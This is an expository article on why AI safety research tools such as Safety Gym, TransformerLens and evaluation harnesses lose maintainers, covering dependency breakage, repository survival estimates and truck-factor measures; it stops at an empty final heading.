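# Keeping academic AI safety research software maintained

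## What maintenance involves and why research software loses it

Software maintenance is the continuing work that keeps released software usable, including fixing faults, adapting to changes in other software, answering users' questions and reviewing outside contributions. AI safety research depends on a lot of software that needs this work, such as libraries for inspecting the insides of neural networks, harnesses that run standard tests on language models, and simulated environments for training agents under safety constraints. Students, research fellows and small teams write much of this software, and many of them have moved on to other work a few years later.

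OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of such simulated environments, in 2019 alongside a paper on safe exploration. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in a Simulated Robotic Arm* (2023) reports that its team gave up on adding a robotic arm to Safety Gym because the software required so many other packages, as well as old versions of Python and TensorFlow.

Nobody had damaged Safety Gym in the meantime. Explaining what did happen takes some vocabulary.

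### Repositories, releases and version numbers

GitHub, a code hosting site, defines a repository as a project's folder together with the revision history of every file in it. A commit is one recorded change to those files. A maintainer is a person with the authority to accept changes and publish releases, which are numbered versions packaged for users. People with write access can commit directly, while anyone else sends a pull request, a proposed change that a maintainer reviews and then accepts or refuses. An outsider who gets no answer, or who wants to develop the code separately, can make a fork, which is a separate copy of the repository.

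A dependency is other software that a program needs. Unseal, a library for studying the internals of language models, draws its visualizations with a fork of the PySvelte package. According to Unseal's PyPI page, users must download that fork separately from an individual's GitHub account, and Unseal's developers "can't give any guarantees" that the rest of Unseal works without it. In this relationship, PySvelte is the upstream package and Unseal the downstream one.

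Dependencies usually cause problems for the software that uses them through breaking changes, which make code written for an earlier version fail or behave differently. Semantic versioning is a convention for announcing such changes through the version number. SemVer's *Semantic Versioning 2.0.0* defines a version number with three parts, MAJOR.MINOR.PATCH, which reflect changes to the package's API (application programming interface), the set of functions that other programs may call. Maintainers raise the patch number for a bug fix that leaves the API unchanged, the minor number for new features that leave old code working, and the major number for any incompatible change. A tool built against version 3.1.0 of a library can therefore accept any version from 3.1.0 up to, but not including, 4.0.0. Before removing a function in a major release, maintainers should publish at least one minor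 release that marks it as deprecated, meaning due for removal.

Semantic versioning (SemVer) lets anything change at any time while a package's major version number is zero, and many of the packages that AI tools depend on have stayed at zero for long periods. TransformerLens, a widely used interpretability library, illustrates two ways to handle such dependencies. The *transformer-lens* page on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source packages, lists version 1.12.0 as requiring accelerate 0.23.0 or later, with no upper limit, and beartype 0.14.1 or later but below 0.15.0. The open range lets a fresh installation pick up versions of accelerate released after TransformerLens was tested, a hazard known in SemVer as "version promiscuity". The closed range prevents this for beartype, but a package that needs beartype 0.15 then cannot share an environment with TransformerLens, a hazard known as "version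 lock". With either choice, someone has to revise the range later.

### Corrective, adaptive and perfective work

*The Dimensions of Maintenance* (Swanson, 1976) divided maintenance into corrective, adaptive and perfective work. The international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software engineering — Software life cycle processes — Maintenance* (2021), still uses these terms.

Corrective maintenance fixes known faults. Ecosyste.ms' list of TransformerLens issues and pull requests includes "Ci hf token empty", which, judging by its title, seems to concern a small fault, a missing access token in the project's automated tests. A more serious fault would be an evaluation harness that counts a refusal as a correct answer.

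Adaptive maintenance keeps software usable while its surroundings change. "Upgrade transformers", from the same list, refers to a newer version of the Hugging Face library from which TransformerLens loads its models. Safety Gym needed adaptive work on a larger scale. It controlled the physics engine MuJoCo through a package called mujoco-py, whose updates and support stopped after 2021. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) introduced a successor that uses MuJoCo directly, but that successor now needs adapting too. A copy of its README (the text file that introduces a repository) at Ecosyste.ms rules out Python 3.11, because of a conflict with the package pygame, and gives Python 3.8 in its example. Google DeepMind's *mujoco 4.0.1* (2026) requires Python 3.11 or later, so a user who follows the README can install only an older MuJoCo.

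Perfective maintenance improves software that already works. Another TransformerLens pull request, "Visualize weight conversions", looks like an example, although the ISO/IEC/IEEE standard now classes new functions separately, as "additive". The standard also uses the term "preventive maintenance" for removing hidden faults before they cause a failure.

Maintainers short of time can drop perfective work and lose little if their users are content, but they cannot drop adaptive work for long, because other people decide when it is needed. Most maintenance effort goes to work other than bug fixing, according to SWEBOK's *Chapter 5*, part of a standard guide to software engineering.

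### Software collapse

In *Sustainable software and reproducible research* (2017), Konrad Hinsen, a researcher at the French research agency CNRS, proposed the term "software collapse" for a program that stops working because the foundations under it have moved, as a house falls in an earthquake. Programmers have long described neglected code as rotting, but he thinks that word wrongly places the fault in the program, which hasn't changed. *Dealing With Software Collapse* develops the point and includes hardware among the foundations.

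Hinsen divides the software scientists use into four layers. Each depends on all those below it, so a change in any lower layer can break the ones above. The right-hand column here shows where AI safety software fits in these layers.

| Layer, from the top | What it contains | In AI safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Project code | Scripts, notebooks and workflows for one study | The experiments behind one paper |
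| Domain tools | Models and methods that a research community shares | Safety Gym, TransformerLens |
| Scientific infrastructure | Libraries that many disciplines use | NumPy, PyTorch, MuJoCo |
| General infrastructure | Operating systems, compilers and the like | Linux, Python, graphics drivers |

Safety Gym has the problems listed in this table. OpenAI has marked the project as an archive with "no updates expected". According to the README on Ecosyste.ms' *Safety Gym* page, its developers tested it on Mac OS Mojave and Ubuntu 16.04. The README asks for Python 3.6 "or greater", though nobody could have known whether future versions would work. Safety Gym depends on mujoco-py, which needs Cython, a tool that turns Python-like code into C. Older versions of mujoco-py do not work with Cython 3 or later, according to the Farama Foundation's *Installation* page for its robotics environments.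 Because mujoco-py compiles part of itself the first time a script imports it, an installation can appear to succeed and the incompatibility show up only when the user runs something, as PyTorch's developers note in their documentation.

Writing down a package's exact version number does not fully protect a program either, because the software beneath that package can still change. In *Cannot install transformers version 4.11.1*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user tries to install one old release, and the installation fails while building tokenizers, one of its dependencies. A reply blames the user's version of Python, which is plausible. Developers usually publish ready-compiled packages only for the Python versions that exist at the time, so on a newer version the installer has to compile the old source code with whatever compilers it finds.

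Hinsen blames changes in underlying software partly on commerce, since some companies profit from constant change in the platforms they control, and partly on security repairs, which affect all the software built on top. He is more critical of the breaking changes that scientists inflict on one another, and singles out NumPy. He objects to the attitude that stability is impossible anyway, so one more break hardly matters. Each break is a serious problem for project code, which almost nobody maintains once the study is over.

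*Is software reproducibility possible and practical?* (Katz, 2017) gives short names to the four ways developers can respond. "Teardown" means accepting a short life for the software and starting again after it collapses. "Repair" means fixing damage as it appears. "Flexible" software would keep working when its dependencies change, but Hinsen knows of no proven technique for writing it. "Bedrock" means building only on dependencies that stay stable. Most active projects choose repair, but a domain tool that keeps changing to stay usable becomes one more unstable dependency for the project code built on it.

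Hinsen would like research software to have more stable foundations. He expects these to cost a lot at the start and less afterwards, and he points to banks that have kept COBOL programs running for decades. Katz accepts that this can be done, citing the military and NASA, but thinks it restricts innovation too much for research. Katz seems closer to the truth about AI safety tools, because a library confined to old foundations could not load this year's models. Hinsen's case is much stronger for the code behind a finished paper, which does not need to load them.

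### How a tool loses its maintainer

Software needs continual attention because of collapse, but the attention stops for other reasons. A company ended its support for Safety Gym and said so. In universities and fellowship programs, support usually ends less deliberately.

A doctoral student, or a fellow with a few months of funding, needs a tool that does not exist and writes one to run an experiment for a paper. The author's job is research, so it is reasonable to treat such code as disposable, and the ISO/IEC/IEEE standard excludes "throw-away" software from its scope. In *Scientific Open-Source Software Is Less Likely to Become Abandoned Than One Might Think!*, Malviya Thakur, Milewicz and colleagues (2025) mention that many such authors have little training in software development and that funders tend to put a low value on software work.

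After the paper comes out, other people run the code on machines and models that its author never tried, and they report problems and ask for features. This is how methods move down Hinsen's stack, from one project into the shared tools of a field. The code now needs more maintenance, but nobody has made a decision about this or changed anyone's duties.

Credit comes from the paper, so a tool's author has already received most of it by the time the tool needs maintenance. A week spent making last year's tool run under this year's Python produces nothing to put in a thesis. In *Howison SciSoft OSSD Class*, a set of teaching slides on scientific software, Howison calls this "publication not maintenance" and notes that longer cycles of use and reuse mean more change. A researcher who returns to a tool after a year away faces a year of breaking changes at once, which makes it tempting to write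 a new tool instead.

Finally the degree, the fellowship or the grant ends. The author takes a job with other priorities. The laboratory may carry on, but its next student needs a paper too, and looking after a predecessor's library is unlikely to yield one. SWEBOK advises organizations to assign responsibility for maintenance to a single group or person. A research group has often never done so, because the author filled the role by default, and so there is no vacancy for anyone to notice. (Burnout and lack of pay can empty the role sooner.)

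A volunteer who offers to maintain the software will spend much of their time understanding code that somebody else wrote, and the person who could explain it has left. If the author's personal accounts control the repository and its releases, the volunteer can only send pull requests that no one reviews, or make a fork and hope that users find it.

This sequence is a tendency, and many projects escape it. Malviya Thakur and colleagues found shorter lives among newer projects with academic participants, but also that scientific projects outlast comparable non-scientific ones. The second result is encouraging, but they concentrated on projects that looked intended to last and left aside the one-off repositories that accompany single papers, where many safety tools start. They reasoned that a neglected script threatens the wider ecosystem far less than the closure of a core mathematics library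 would. That seems right, unless someone has quietly started to depend on the script.

### Why safety tools are more exposed

Hinsen divides the maintenance of a domain tool into preventing collapse and adding new models and methods as the science advances. The second job takes much more work for AI safety tools than for a linear algebra library, because companies keep replacing the AI systems under study.

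An interpretability library such as TransformerLens loads a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, and rearranges them into a common layout so that the same analysis works on models from different developers. If a new architecture names its parts differently or contains a part that doesn't fit the layout, someone must write a conversion and check that the converted model still computes the same outputs. New architectures arrive every few months. A library that misses several of them still installs and still analyzes the old models, but people are mostly worried about the new ones.

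Many evaluation tools send prompts to a company's model through its API and score the replies, without ever handling the weights. IEEE's *Software maintenance* overview lists changes to external APIs as a cause of adaptive work, alongside operating system upgrades and database migrations. The comparison is only partly fair, because a researcher can keep an old copy of Linux or NumPy, but nobody outside the company can keep an old copy of a commercial model. If the company withdraws the model, or changes it under the same name, researchers can't recover the earlier behavior, however careful they were about version numbers. Someone can still take Katz's repair option by pointing the tool at a newer model, but they can't repeat the old measurement.

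Unmaintained research software can give wrong results without showing any sign of failure. Laurent Gatto's *The tragic death of open source research software* lists ways such software lets its users down, including code that is no longer available, code that will not install, and code that runs on the user's data but gives results that make no sense. An evaluation harness can also give wrong results that look sensible. If it detects refusals by searching for a fixed set of phrases, and a newer model declines in different words, it records compliance and the model appears more dangerous than it is. If it wraps each question in a format designed for an older model, a newer one may answer badly and score low on a test of hazardous skills, which makes it appear safer than it is. Test questions can also leak into training data, after which a good result may reflect memory. In each case the program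 finishes without an error message, so someone deciding whether a model is safe to release may rely on a misleading result, which is worse than having a harness that will not install.

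## Estimating how long a research repository will last

People who are thinking of building on a research tool want to know how many more years it will be usable. Two measurements are relevant. Commit activity is whether anyone is still changing the code, which is easy to check in a repository's public history. Executability is whether someone can install and run the code today, which they can only find out by trying.

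A project can receive commits every week and still fail to install on a new machine, while a small finished program may run for years after its last commit. Researchers who study software lifespan still mostly measure it by commits, because a script can collect them for thousands of repositories. They usually call a repository inactive, or even abandoned, after about six months without a commit.

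### Allowing for tools that are still active

Averaging the lifespans of tools that have gone inactive tends to underestimate the typical lifespan, because it leaves out the tools that are still active. Counting the present ages of active tools as their lifespans is not much better, since those tools will get older. Statisticians call such cases censored, meaning that the tool has lasted at least this long and nobody knows how much longer it will last.

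The Kaplan-Meier method includes each censored case up to the age at which it was last observed. Suppose that, of six tools, three went inactive at ages one, three and four years, and three are still active at ages two, five and six. At each age when a tool went inactive, the method calculates what share of the tools under observation at that age stayed active.

| Age in years | Tools under observation | Went inactive | Share that carried on | Estimated survival |
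|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 83% |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 63% |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 42% |

Each estimate is the product of the shares so far, so the last is 5/6 × 3/4 × 2/3. The two-year-old tool is one of the six at age one and is removed before age three, but it isn't counted as a failure. In general, the estimated survival at age t is the product of (1 − d/n) over every age up to t at which d out of n tools went inactive. The median is the first age at which the estimate is half or less, here four years. Averaging the ages at which the three inactive tools stopped would have given 2.7 years.

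The method assumes that censored tools have the same prospects as other tools of their age. This is doubtful for software, because tools censored at a young age are recent releases, which may not last as long as tools from ten years ago did.

### Robustness-testing tools

Among software with a published survival estimate, the closest to safety software is a set of 28 robustness-testing tools, which check whether a machine-learning model still works when someone disturbs its inputs. In *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) started with 11 tools from an earlier review, then searched GitHub with 43 terms and kept 17 of the 334 additional candidates they found. They wanted reusable, documented software, so they rejected tutorials, loose collections of scripts and code that only reproduced one paper.

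They counted a tool as active if its main branch had received a commit in the 180 days before 21 January 2026. Of the 28 tools, five were active, 22 were inactive, and one, PromptBench, had been archived by its owner. For the survival estimate, they excluded PromptBench and counted each inactive tool as ending 180 days after its last commit. The median survival time was 40.63 months. This includes the 180 days without commits, so the typical tool received its last commit a little less than three years after its first.

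An estimated 92.44% of tools were still active after one year and 30.42% after five. Between those ages, about a quarter of the remaining tools went inactive each year. The same paper also gives, without explanation, a second set of results with a median lifetime of 2.89 years and 25.5% of tools active after five. This median is 180 days lower than the first set's, so the second set probably counts a tool's life only up to its last commit. Few tools in the sample were old enough to provide much evidence about what happens after five years.

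CleverHans, a library for testing models with adversarial inputs, shows how little a repository's popularity has to do with how long it lasts. It had 108 contributors and 6,402 stars (bookmarks that GitHub users give to repositories they like), the most stars of the 28 repositories. Its last commit was in 2023, though users gave it another 221 stars in 2025.

The count of five depends a good deal on the 180-day rule. According to the dates Owotogbe and colleagues list, 11 of the tools had a commit in 2025, but six of these had their last commit before late July. A one-year rule could have doubled the number of tools counted as active.

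### Larger scientific projects

Malviya Thakur and colleagues (2025) estimated much longer lifespans for scientific software in general. They began with 131 million public projects and kept those with more than 300 commits, at least three authors, more than six consecutive months of activity and a last commit after November 2018. They then used language models to identify 18,247 scientific projects from their README files and sort them by field and by layer of Hinsen's stack.

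The study's main measure is the restricted mean survival time, the average number of years a project stays active during its first 15. It was 6.44 years overall, 3.94 for publication-specific code, 6.52 for domain tools and 7.44 for scientific infrastructure. Computer science had the lowest average of the 13 fields, at 5.74 years.

They also estimated hazard ratios, which compare the risk of going inactive between projects that are otherwise alike. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a higher ratio means a higher risk. If the baseline project has a 50% chance of surviving some period, the other project's chance is 0.5 raised to the power of the ratio.

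| Characteristic | Hazard ratio | An even chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Academic participants | 1.08 | 47% |
| Government participants | 0.86 | 55% |
| Scientific rather than other software | 0.92 | 53% |
| Infrastructure rather than publication-specific code | 0.55 | 68% |

Academic involvement makes little difference to how long a project lasts, but the measure is crude. A project counted as academic only if a core author used an email address ending in .edu. This misses most universities outside the United States and every student who commits from a personal account, so the true effect could well be larger. The type of software matters far more than whether academics write it, and projects with more core authors or more downstream projects also tend to last longer.

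The comparison with other software used two non-scientific projects for each scientific one, matched on commits, authors and starting date. Scientific software has a real but small advantage.

### Why the estimates differ

The median lifespan is about three years for robustness tools, while the mean is more than six for scientific projects. Part of the gap arises because a few very long-lived projects raise the mean but not the median. Most of the rest probably comes from the different rules for including projects in each sample.

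Only 11 of the 28 robustness tools had more than 300 commits, so the other 17 could not have entered the larger study. The median difference between the calendar years of a tool's first and last commits was four years for those 11 and one year for the other 17. Some of the smaller tools are young, and a long-lived tool has more time to collect commits, but a filter that removes most small tools will still remove many short-lived ones.

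Because projects needed a commit after November 2018 to be included, one begun in 2008 is in the sample only if somebody was still working on it a decade later. The sample therefore leaves out old projects that had already failed, which probably raises the averages. This may also explain some of the higher risk that Malviya Thakur and colleagues (2025) found among newer projects (a hazard ratio of 1.86), which they thought might reflect a change in open-source culture. The comparison with non-scientific software is less affected, because both groups passed the same filters.

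Without such filters, the lifespans are very short. In *FAIR and Open Computer Science Research Software*, Hasselbring, Carr and colleagues (2019) measured the time from first to last commit in about 5,000 repositories with links to publications. For 1,204 repositories that cited a paper, mostly in computational science, the median was 15 days, and a third lasted less than a day. One genetics repository received all its commits on 5 September 2014. Hasselbring and colleagues suspected that the researchers behind these repositories worked in private and uploaded the code once the paper was out.

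The figures for the other two groups are harder to interpret. Repositories cited in the ACM's computer science library had a median of five years, but these included company-maintained frameworks that researchers only use. Repositories mentioned in arXiv preprints, many of them about AI, had a median of eight months, and 75% of those were still live. Because of the same censoring problem, eight months may mostly reflect how recently the projects had started.

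*An Explorative Study of GitHub Repositories of AI Papers* (Zhang, 2019) found that, of 1,798 repositories, 44% had fewer than ten commits and only 20% had received a commit in the previous 90 days.

| Study | What could enter | Typical life |
|---|---|---|
| Hasselbring and colleagues | Repositories that cite a paper | Median 15 days |
| Owotogbe and colleagues | Reusable robustness tools | Median 3.39 years, including 180 silent days |
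| Malviya Thakur and colleagues (2025) | Publication-specific code with over 300 commits | Mean 3.94 years |
| Malviya Thakur and colleagues (2025) | Infrastructure with over 300 commits | Mean 7.44 years |

The figures are compatible because they describe different kinds of repository. Most repositories behind papers become inactive almost as soon as they are released, reusable tools stay active for a few years, and larger shared projects that survive their early years often stay active for many more.

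### When an inactive project comes back

Some projects that researchers label as abandoned are only paused. In *Beyond the Grave*, Malviya Thakur, Vasilescu and Mockus (2026) re-examined the same scientific projects using different cut-offs for inactivity. All 18,030 projects with usable dates counted as abandoned with a one-month cut-off, compared with 8,010 with a 36-month cut-off.

Nearly a quarter of the projects that met the six-month test for abandonment in August 2023, 2,984 in all, had apparently revived. Students examined 750 of these by hand, favoring projects with more stars. About 28% had recovered properly, with more than 100 new commits and work continuing, while 32% had revived and then faded again. In another 11.5%, the revival consisted of automated commits or a burst of at most five commits. Some of the 750 had never stopped and only looked inactive on the day of the count.

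Projects that made a lasting recovery had been silent for a median of three months, compared with nine months for those that did not recover. Exceptions included 36 projects that came back after a median of 16.5 months and were all active when the students checked. Six months of silence is therefore a reason to worry about a tool, but two years is much better evidence that nobody will resume work on it.

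A gap in activity doesn't always mean that a project has been neglected. The students could identify a reason for the gap in 308 cases. In 156 of these, the project had reached a stable release or another milestone, and in 91 the maintainers had left or burned out. Only 29 projects had stopped because a paper or thesis was finished, though that share might be higher among the obscure projects that the sample mostly missed.

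### Whether the code still runs

A commit history doesn't show whether code still runs. In *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software*, Shulepov (2026) planned to make small changes to machine-learning repositories, such as using a different random seed, and see whether the repositories' own tests or examples would detect them. This required first running the unchanged code to find out whether it still worked.

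The code ran in 13 of 39 cases. The obstacles included packages that no longer exist in usable form, functions removed in later versions, undocumented requirements and a need for special hardware. Shulepov then tried to repair 18 of the failures by changing the software environment but not the source code, and got 11 of them running, which brought the total to 24. More might have been recoverable, since eight failures got no serious attempt.

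The cases were not a random sample. Each repository had to contain a usable test, example or experiment and one of four code patterns, such as an exact version number for a dependency. Repositories without any instructions were therefore unlikely to be included, and ordinary paper code probably does worse than these cases.

An older study covers far more code but gave each file less attention. Trisovic, Lau and colleagues (2021), in *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution*, automatically ran files in R, a statistical programming language, from 2,109 replication packages (the data and code that accompany a paper). Among files that either finished or crashed, 25% finished. After a script had fixed common problems, 40% did. About half of all files ran out of time, and these percentages leave them out. (The abstract puts the crash rate after fixing at 56%, which does not match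 the 60% implied by the results table.)

People get further than automated scripts when trying to run research code, but it takes them a long time. Muttakin, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research*, spent about 650 hours on 100 replication packages from a leading software engineering conference. They got 40 to run completely, 13 of them without any changes, and another 24 to run in part.

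These studies used different languages and methods, but their results are fairly close. Between 13% and 33% of the code ran as found, and between 40% and 62% ran after repair.

Some of the R files would have failed on anyone else's machine from the first day because they referred to folders on their author's own computer, so not all of these failures are due to decay. Measuring decay would require running the same code when it is published and again some years later, which none of these studies did.

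Muttakin and colleagues found that age did not reliably predict whether a package would run. All four packages from 2015 and 2016 failed, but 8 of the 11 from 2021 ran completely, compared with 7 of the 22 from 2024. Age was more clearly related to whether the code could still be downloaded. About 36% of the links in papers from 2015 still worked, against 94% for 2024, although authors also moved to more durable hosting over that period.

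Documentation was a better predictor of whether a package would run. Of the packages that had a project description, system requirements, installation steps, instructions for running the code and a way to check the results, 85.7% ran. None of the packages that lacked all five ran. Careful authors may also write better code, so adding a README to a broken repository would not necessarily help as much. Zhang found that only 5.1% of repositories for AI papers had a Dockerfile or a Conda environment file, either of which lets a computer rebuild much of the original setup automatically.

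Code that runs can still give the wrong answer. Only 14 of the 40 packages that ran completely reproduced the results in their papers. In Shulepov's experiment, the repositories' own checks caught 2 of 23 changes that altered the computation. Running the bundled example without an error therefore shows little more than that the installation works.

### A rough life expectancy for one repository

These results support only a rough estimate. Making it takes an hour or two, plus installation time.

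1. Decide what kind of software it is. If it is the code behind one paper, assume that its authors have finished with it and go straight to step 5. If it is a reusable tool, use the survival figures for robustness tools. If many other projects depend on it, expect it to last longer.

2. Find the last commit that a person made, ignoring automated updates. A gap of up to three months is normal. After six months, look for an explanation, such as a stable release or a notice from the maintainer. After a year or more without an explanation, plan as though nobody will return. An archived repository needs no estimate.

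3. If the tool is active, take off about a quarter for each year ahead. That leaves a chance of about 75% that it will still be active in one year, 57% in two and 43% in three.

4. Adjust for what is known about the people. Several core developers or a long list of downstream projects justify a higher figure. A single author who graduates next summer justifies a much lower one, and the graduation date is worth more than any average. Ignore the stars. Slow replies are not much of a warning either: the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, the busiest of the five active robustness tools, took 173 days on average to close an issue.

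5. Install the tool on a clean machine by following its instructions, and reproduce one published number. Set a limit beforehand. Muttakin and colleagues stopped after four hours on a problem they could not solve if the documentation was poor.

6. Write down both findings with the date and the exact version, and repeat the check every six months for as long as anything important depends on the tool.

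Suppose a doctoral student wrote most of a two-year-old library for examining a model's internal activity, two friends contribute now and then, and the last commit was five weeks ago. The starting estimate of the chance that the library will last another two years is 57%. If the student has three years of funding left, there is no reason to change that estimate. If the thesis is due in the spring, one in three is a more sensible guess, although that number doesn't come from a study. If the library also installs in ten minutes and reproduces a figure from its paper, it is safe to use for a project that ends this year, but risky as the foundation of a five-year program unless someone is prepared to take it over.

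The weakest part of this procedure is the estimate that a quarter of tools are lost each year. It is based on 27 robustness tools, few of them old, and these may not resemble the software in question.

### The missing figures for alignment and interpretability code

No study has yet produced a survival curve for interpretability libraries, safety evaluation harnesses, or code that trains sparse autoencoders (small networks that split a model's internal activity into separate features). Only three of the 28 robustness tools were made for large language models. The scientific projects include many from computer science but have no separate category for safety, and a fellow's three-month project would rarely have passed the filters. The two studies from 2019 cover AI papers but are older than most of the software that alignment researchers now use.

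There are no comparable figures for executability either. Existing measures can't show how often a safety tool that still runs gives correct results on models released after its last commit, which would be particularly useful to know.

In a few days, someone could collect the repositories linked from alignment papers and fellowship projects, including the tiny ones, and apply the Kaplan-Meier method to their first and last commits to estimate how long they stay active. Testing whether the code runs would take longer. At the rate of Muttakin and colleagues, 500 repositories would take about 3,250 hours of skilled work, although AI agents could now do much of it.

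## Measuring how far a project depends on one person

How long a tool lasts depends a good deal on how many people could maintain it. Software engineers measure this with the truck factor, also called the bus factor, which is the smallest number of developers whose departure would leave a project in serious trouble. A project with a truck factor of 1 depends on a single person.

People worried about software projects depending on one person before the term "truck factor" existed. In 1994 an employee of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology posted an imaginary death notice for Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, to the language's mailing list. The employee had just come from a meeting where the main objection to using Python was that it might not survive without van Rossum. *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (Avelino, Passos and colleagues, 2016) retells this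 story and then gives a way to calculate a project's truck factor from its repository's history.

### Calculating a truck factor

Their algorithm has five steps.

1. List the source files in the latest version of the code, leaving out documentation, images, examples and third-party libraries.
2. Merge aliases. Git, the program that records the commits, identifies people by name and email address, so one developer can look like several. The algorithm combines entries that share an email address or whose names differ by at most one character.
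3. Trace the history of each file, including any earlier names it had, and record who created it and who changed it.
4. Calculate every developer's degree of authorship for every file they have worked on, and use it to decide who counts as an author of that file.
5. Remove the developer who is an author of the most files. Repeat until more than half of the files have no author left. The number of people removed is the truck factor.

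The degree of authorship (DOA) of one developer for one file is:

DOA = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise. DL is the number of changes the developer has made to the file, and AC is the number of changes by everyone else. The coefficients come from earlier experiments on other software. A developer counts as an author if their score is at least 3.293 and more than 75% of the highest score for that file. A file can have several authors. "Author" here means someone who should be able to maintain the file from now on, whether or not they created it.

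The formula favors whoever created the file. Suppose a founder creates a file and changes it ten times, and then a second developer starts working on it.

| Second developer's changes | Founder's score | Second developer's score | Lower score as a share of the higher | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.46 | 3.34 | 61% | Founder |
| 9 | 5.29 | 4.00 | 76% | Both |
| 26 | 4.97 | 6.79 | 73% | Second developer |

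The second developer becomes an author at the ninth change, but the founder remains an author until the twenty-sixth, even if the founder left years ago.

In a hypothetical library of 40 files, the founder is an author of 26, a second developer of nine others and a third developer of the remaining five. Without the founder, only 14 files (35%) still have an author, so the truck factor is 1. Suppose the second developer then works on the founder's files and becomes an author of ten of them. Without the founder, 24 files (60%) now have an author, so the algorithm continues and removes the second developer, who has 19 files. Only five files then have an author, so the truck factor is 2. If each of the ten files resembled the one in the table, the second developer would have needed about 90 changes to become an author of them all.

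The truck factor depends heavily on which files are counted. Homebrew, a program for installing software on Macs, had a truck factor of 250 when Avelino and colleagues included the thousands of short installation recipes that its users contribute, and 2 when they left the recipes out. An evaluation harness could also have a misleadingly high truck factor if outsiders contribute most of its test definitions but only two people understand the code that runs them.

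### Whether developers agree with the estimates

Avelino and colleagues ran the algorithm on 133 popular GitHub projects. The truck factor was 1 for 34% of them and 2 for another 31%. The Linux kernel had the highest, at 57. They then opened an issue in each project that allowed it and asked the developers what they thought.

Among projects that gave a clear answer, 84% agreed at least partly that the algorithm had identified their main developers. Only 53% agreed at least partly that losing those developers would put the project in trouble. Most of those who disagreed said someone else could take over.

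Members of several projects also complained that the people on the list had already left. A developer of Kivy, a Python library for building user interfaces, said the analysis was biased toward "capital (existing files) rather than activity (current commits)". The objection is fair, because the formula gives a commit from ten years ago the same weight as one from last week. For a research tool whose founder has graduated, the algorithm may well list the founder and omit the person doing the work now.

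### What happens when the main developers leave

Researchers can check the claim that somebody else would take over. In *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019) started with the 500 most-starred GitHub projects in each of six programming languages. They dropped repositories that weren't software, and projects that had incomplete histories, less than two years of activity, or a notice that nobody maintained them. Of the 1,932 projects left, 57% had a truck factor of 1.

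The researchers recalculated each project's truck factor for every year of its life. They considered a project to have lost its main developers if everyone in its truck factor group had made their last commit at least a year before the project's latest commit. By this measure, 315 projects (16%) had lost their main developers. About two-thirds of these losses were in projects that depended on one person, and 59% came in the first two years of development.

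Of the 315 projects, 128 (41%) survived, meaning that at least one new person did enough work to join the truck factor group. In 86% of these projects exactly one person joined, so many of them probably still depended on a single developer. Of the rescues, 64% came in the first year and 23% in the second. In about half of the surviving projects the rescuers had all contributed before the loss, and in another 41% they had all arrived afterwards.

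The researchers also wrote to the rescuers, and 33 replied. Over half of those who gave a reason had taken on the work because they used the software themselves. The most common source of help was friendly and active owners or members, which 12 people mentioned, far more than mentioned any technical quality such as clean code or automated testing. The most common obstacle was lack of time (seven people), followed by difficulty getting access to the main repository (five), sometimes because the owner was no longer there to grant it. A founder can therefore address two of the main influences on a project's survival by answering newcomers' first pull requests and giving someone else write access before leaving.

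A survival rate of 41% is probably too optimistic for safety research tools. The sample included only very popular projects and excluded those whose owners had declared them unmaintained. The definition of a loss also compares a developer's last commit with the project's last commit. Taken literally, it would miss a project whose commits stopped on the day its only developer left, which is how a lot of research code ends. There is also an error in the other direction, because some of the departures were only long breaks. 18% of the main developers had at some point gone more than a year between commits.

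### Commit shares in safety libraries

A simpler measure is the share of commits that the most active person made. Anyone with a copy of a repository can count commits per person over the last year with the command `git shortlog -sne --since="1 year ago" HEAD`. Ecosyste.ms publishes this as a "development distribution score", which is 1 minus the top committer's share, so a score near 0 means that one person made almost all the commits.

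Public figures exist for three evaluation harnesses: EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, Stanford's HELM and the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. The figures for Inspect count pull requests instead of commits.

| Harness | Date of figures | Top contributor's share, all time | Top contributor's share, past year |
|---|---|---|---|
| lm-evaluation-harness | 1 May 2025 | 23% of 2,953 commits | 24% of 390 commits |
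| HELM | About May 2025 | 24% of 4,497 commits | 65% of 785 commits |
| Inspect | About September 2025 | 41% of 1,613 pull requests | Not published |

The first two harnesses look almost identical over their whole histories but very different over the past year. According to Ecosyste.ms' *helm* page, two people had each made nearly a quarter of all HELM's commits. In the most recent year, 46 people contributed, but one account made about 65% of that year's commits. That account must belong to one of those two people, because nobody else had made more than 313 commits in total. HELM therefore depended much more on one developer in the past year than its full history suggests.

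lm-evaluation-harness had changed hands in the meantime. Ecosyste.ms lists one developer with 687 commits, more than anyone else, but that person had made only eight of the last 390. Someone else had made 92, and the remaining work was spread over more than 150 people. On this measure it was the least concentrated of the three.

Aliases also affect this measure. One lm-evaluation-harness developer appears twice, with 407 commits from one email address and 49 from another. Counting the two addresses as one person reduces the number of committers needed to reach half of all commits from four to three. The effect is larger for Inspect, where Ecosyste.ms' *inspect-ai* page lists 475 pull requests from jjallaire and 180 from jjallaire-aisi. These look like one developer's personal and work accounts, and including the second raises that developer's share from 29% to 41%. Most of Inspect's pull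 requests were less than a year old, so its missing figure for the past year is unlikely to be very different.

There is less evidence for the two interpretability libraries. In a short Ecosyste.ms list of TransformerLens pull requests from early February 2025, one account had opened four of the six whose authors are visible. This is consistent with a project that has one very active maintainer, but six pull requests from one week are too few to establish it. Bloom and Chanin (2024) name only themselves as maintainers of *SAELens*, a library for training sparse autoencoders. Two named maintainers are a better sign than one, but we don't know from this how they divide the work.

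Commit shares are best for spotting a change within one project. They are less reliable for comparing projects, because some teams combine all the work in a pull request into one commit and others keep every small step. A high share isn't necessarily a bad sign. A full-time engineer who makes 65% of the commits may be the reason the tool works, and the project would be no safer if that engineer did less. But the share shows how much work someone would have to take over if the engineer left.

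### Reviews, research knowledge and passwords

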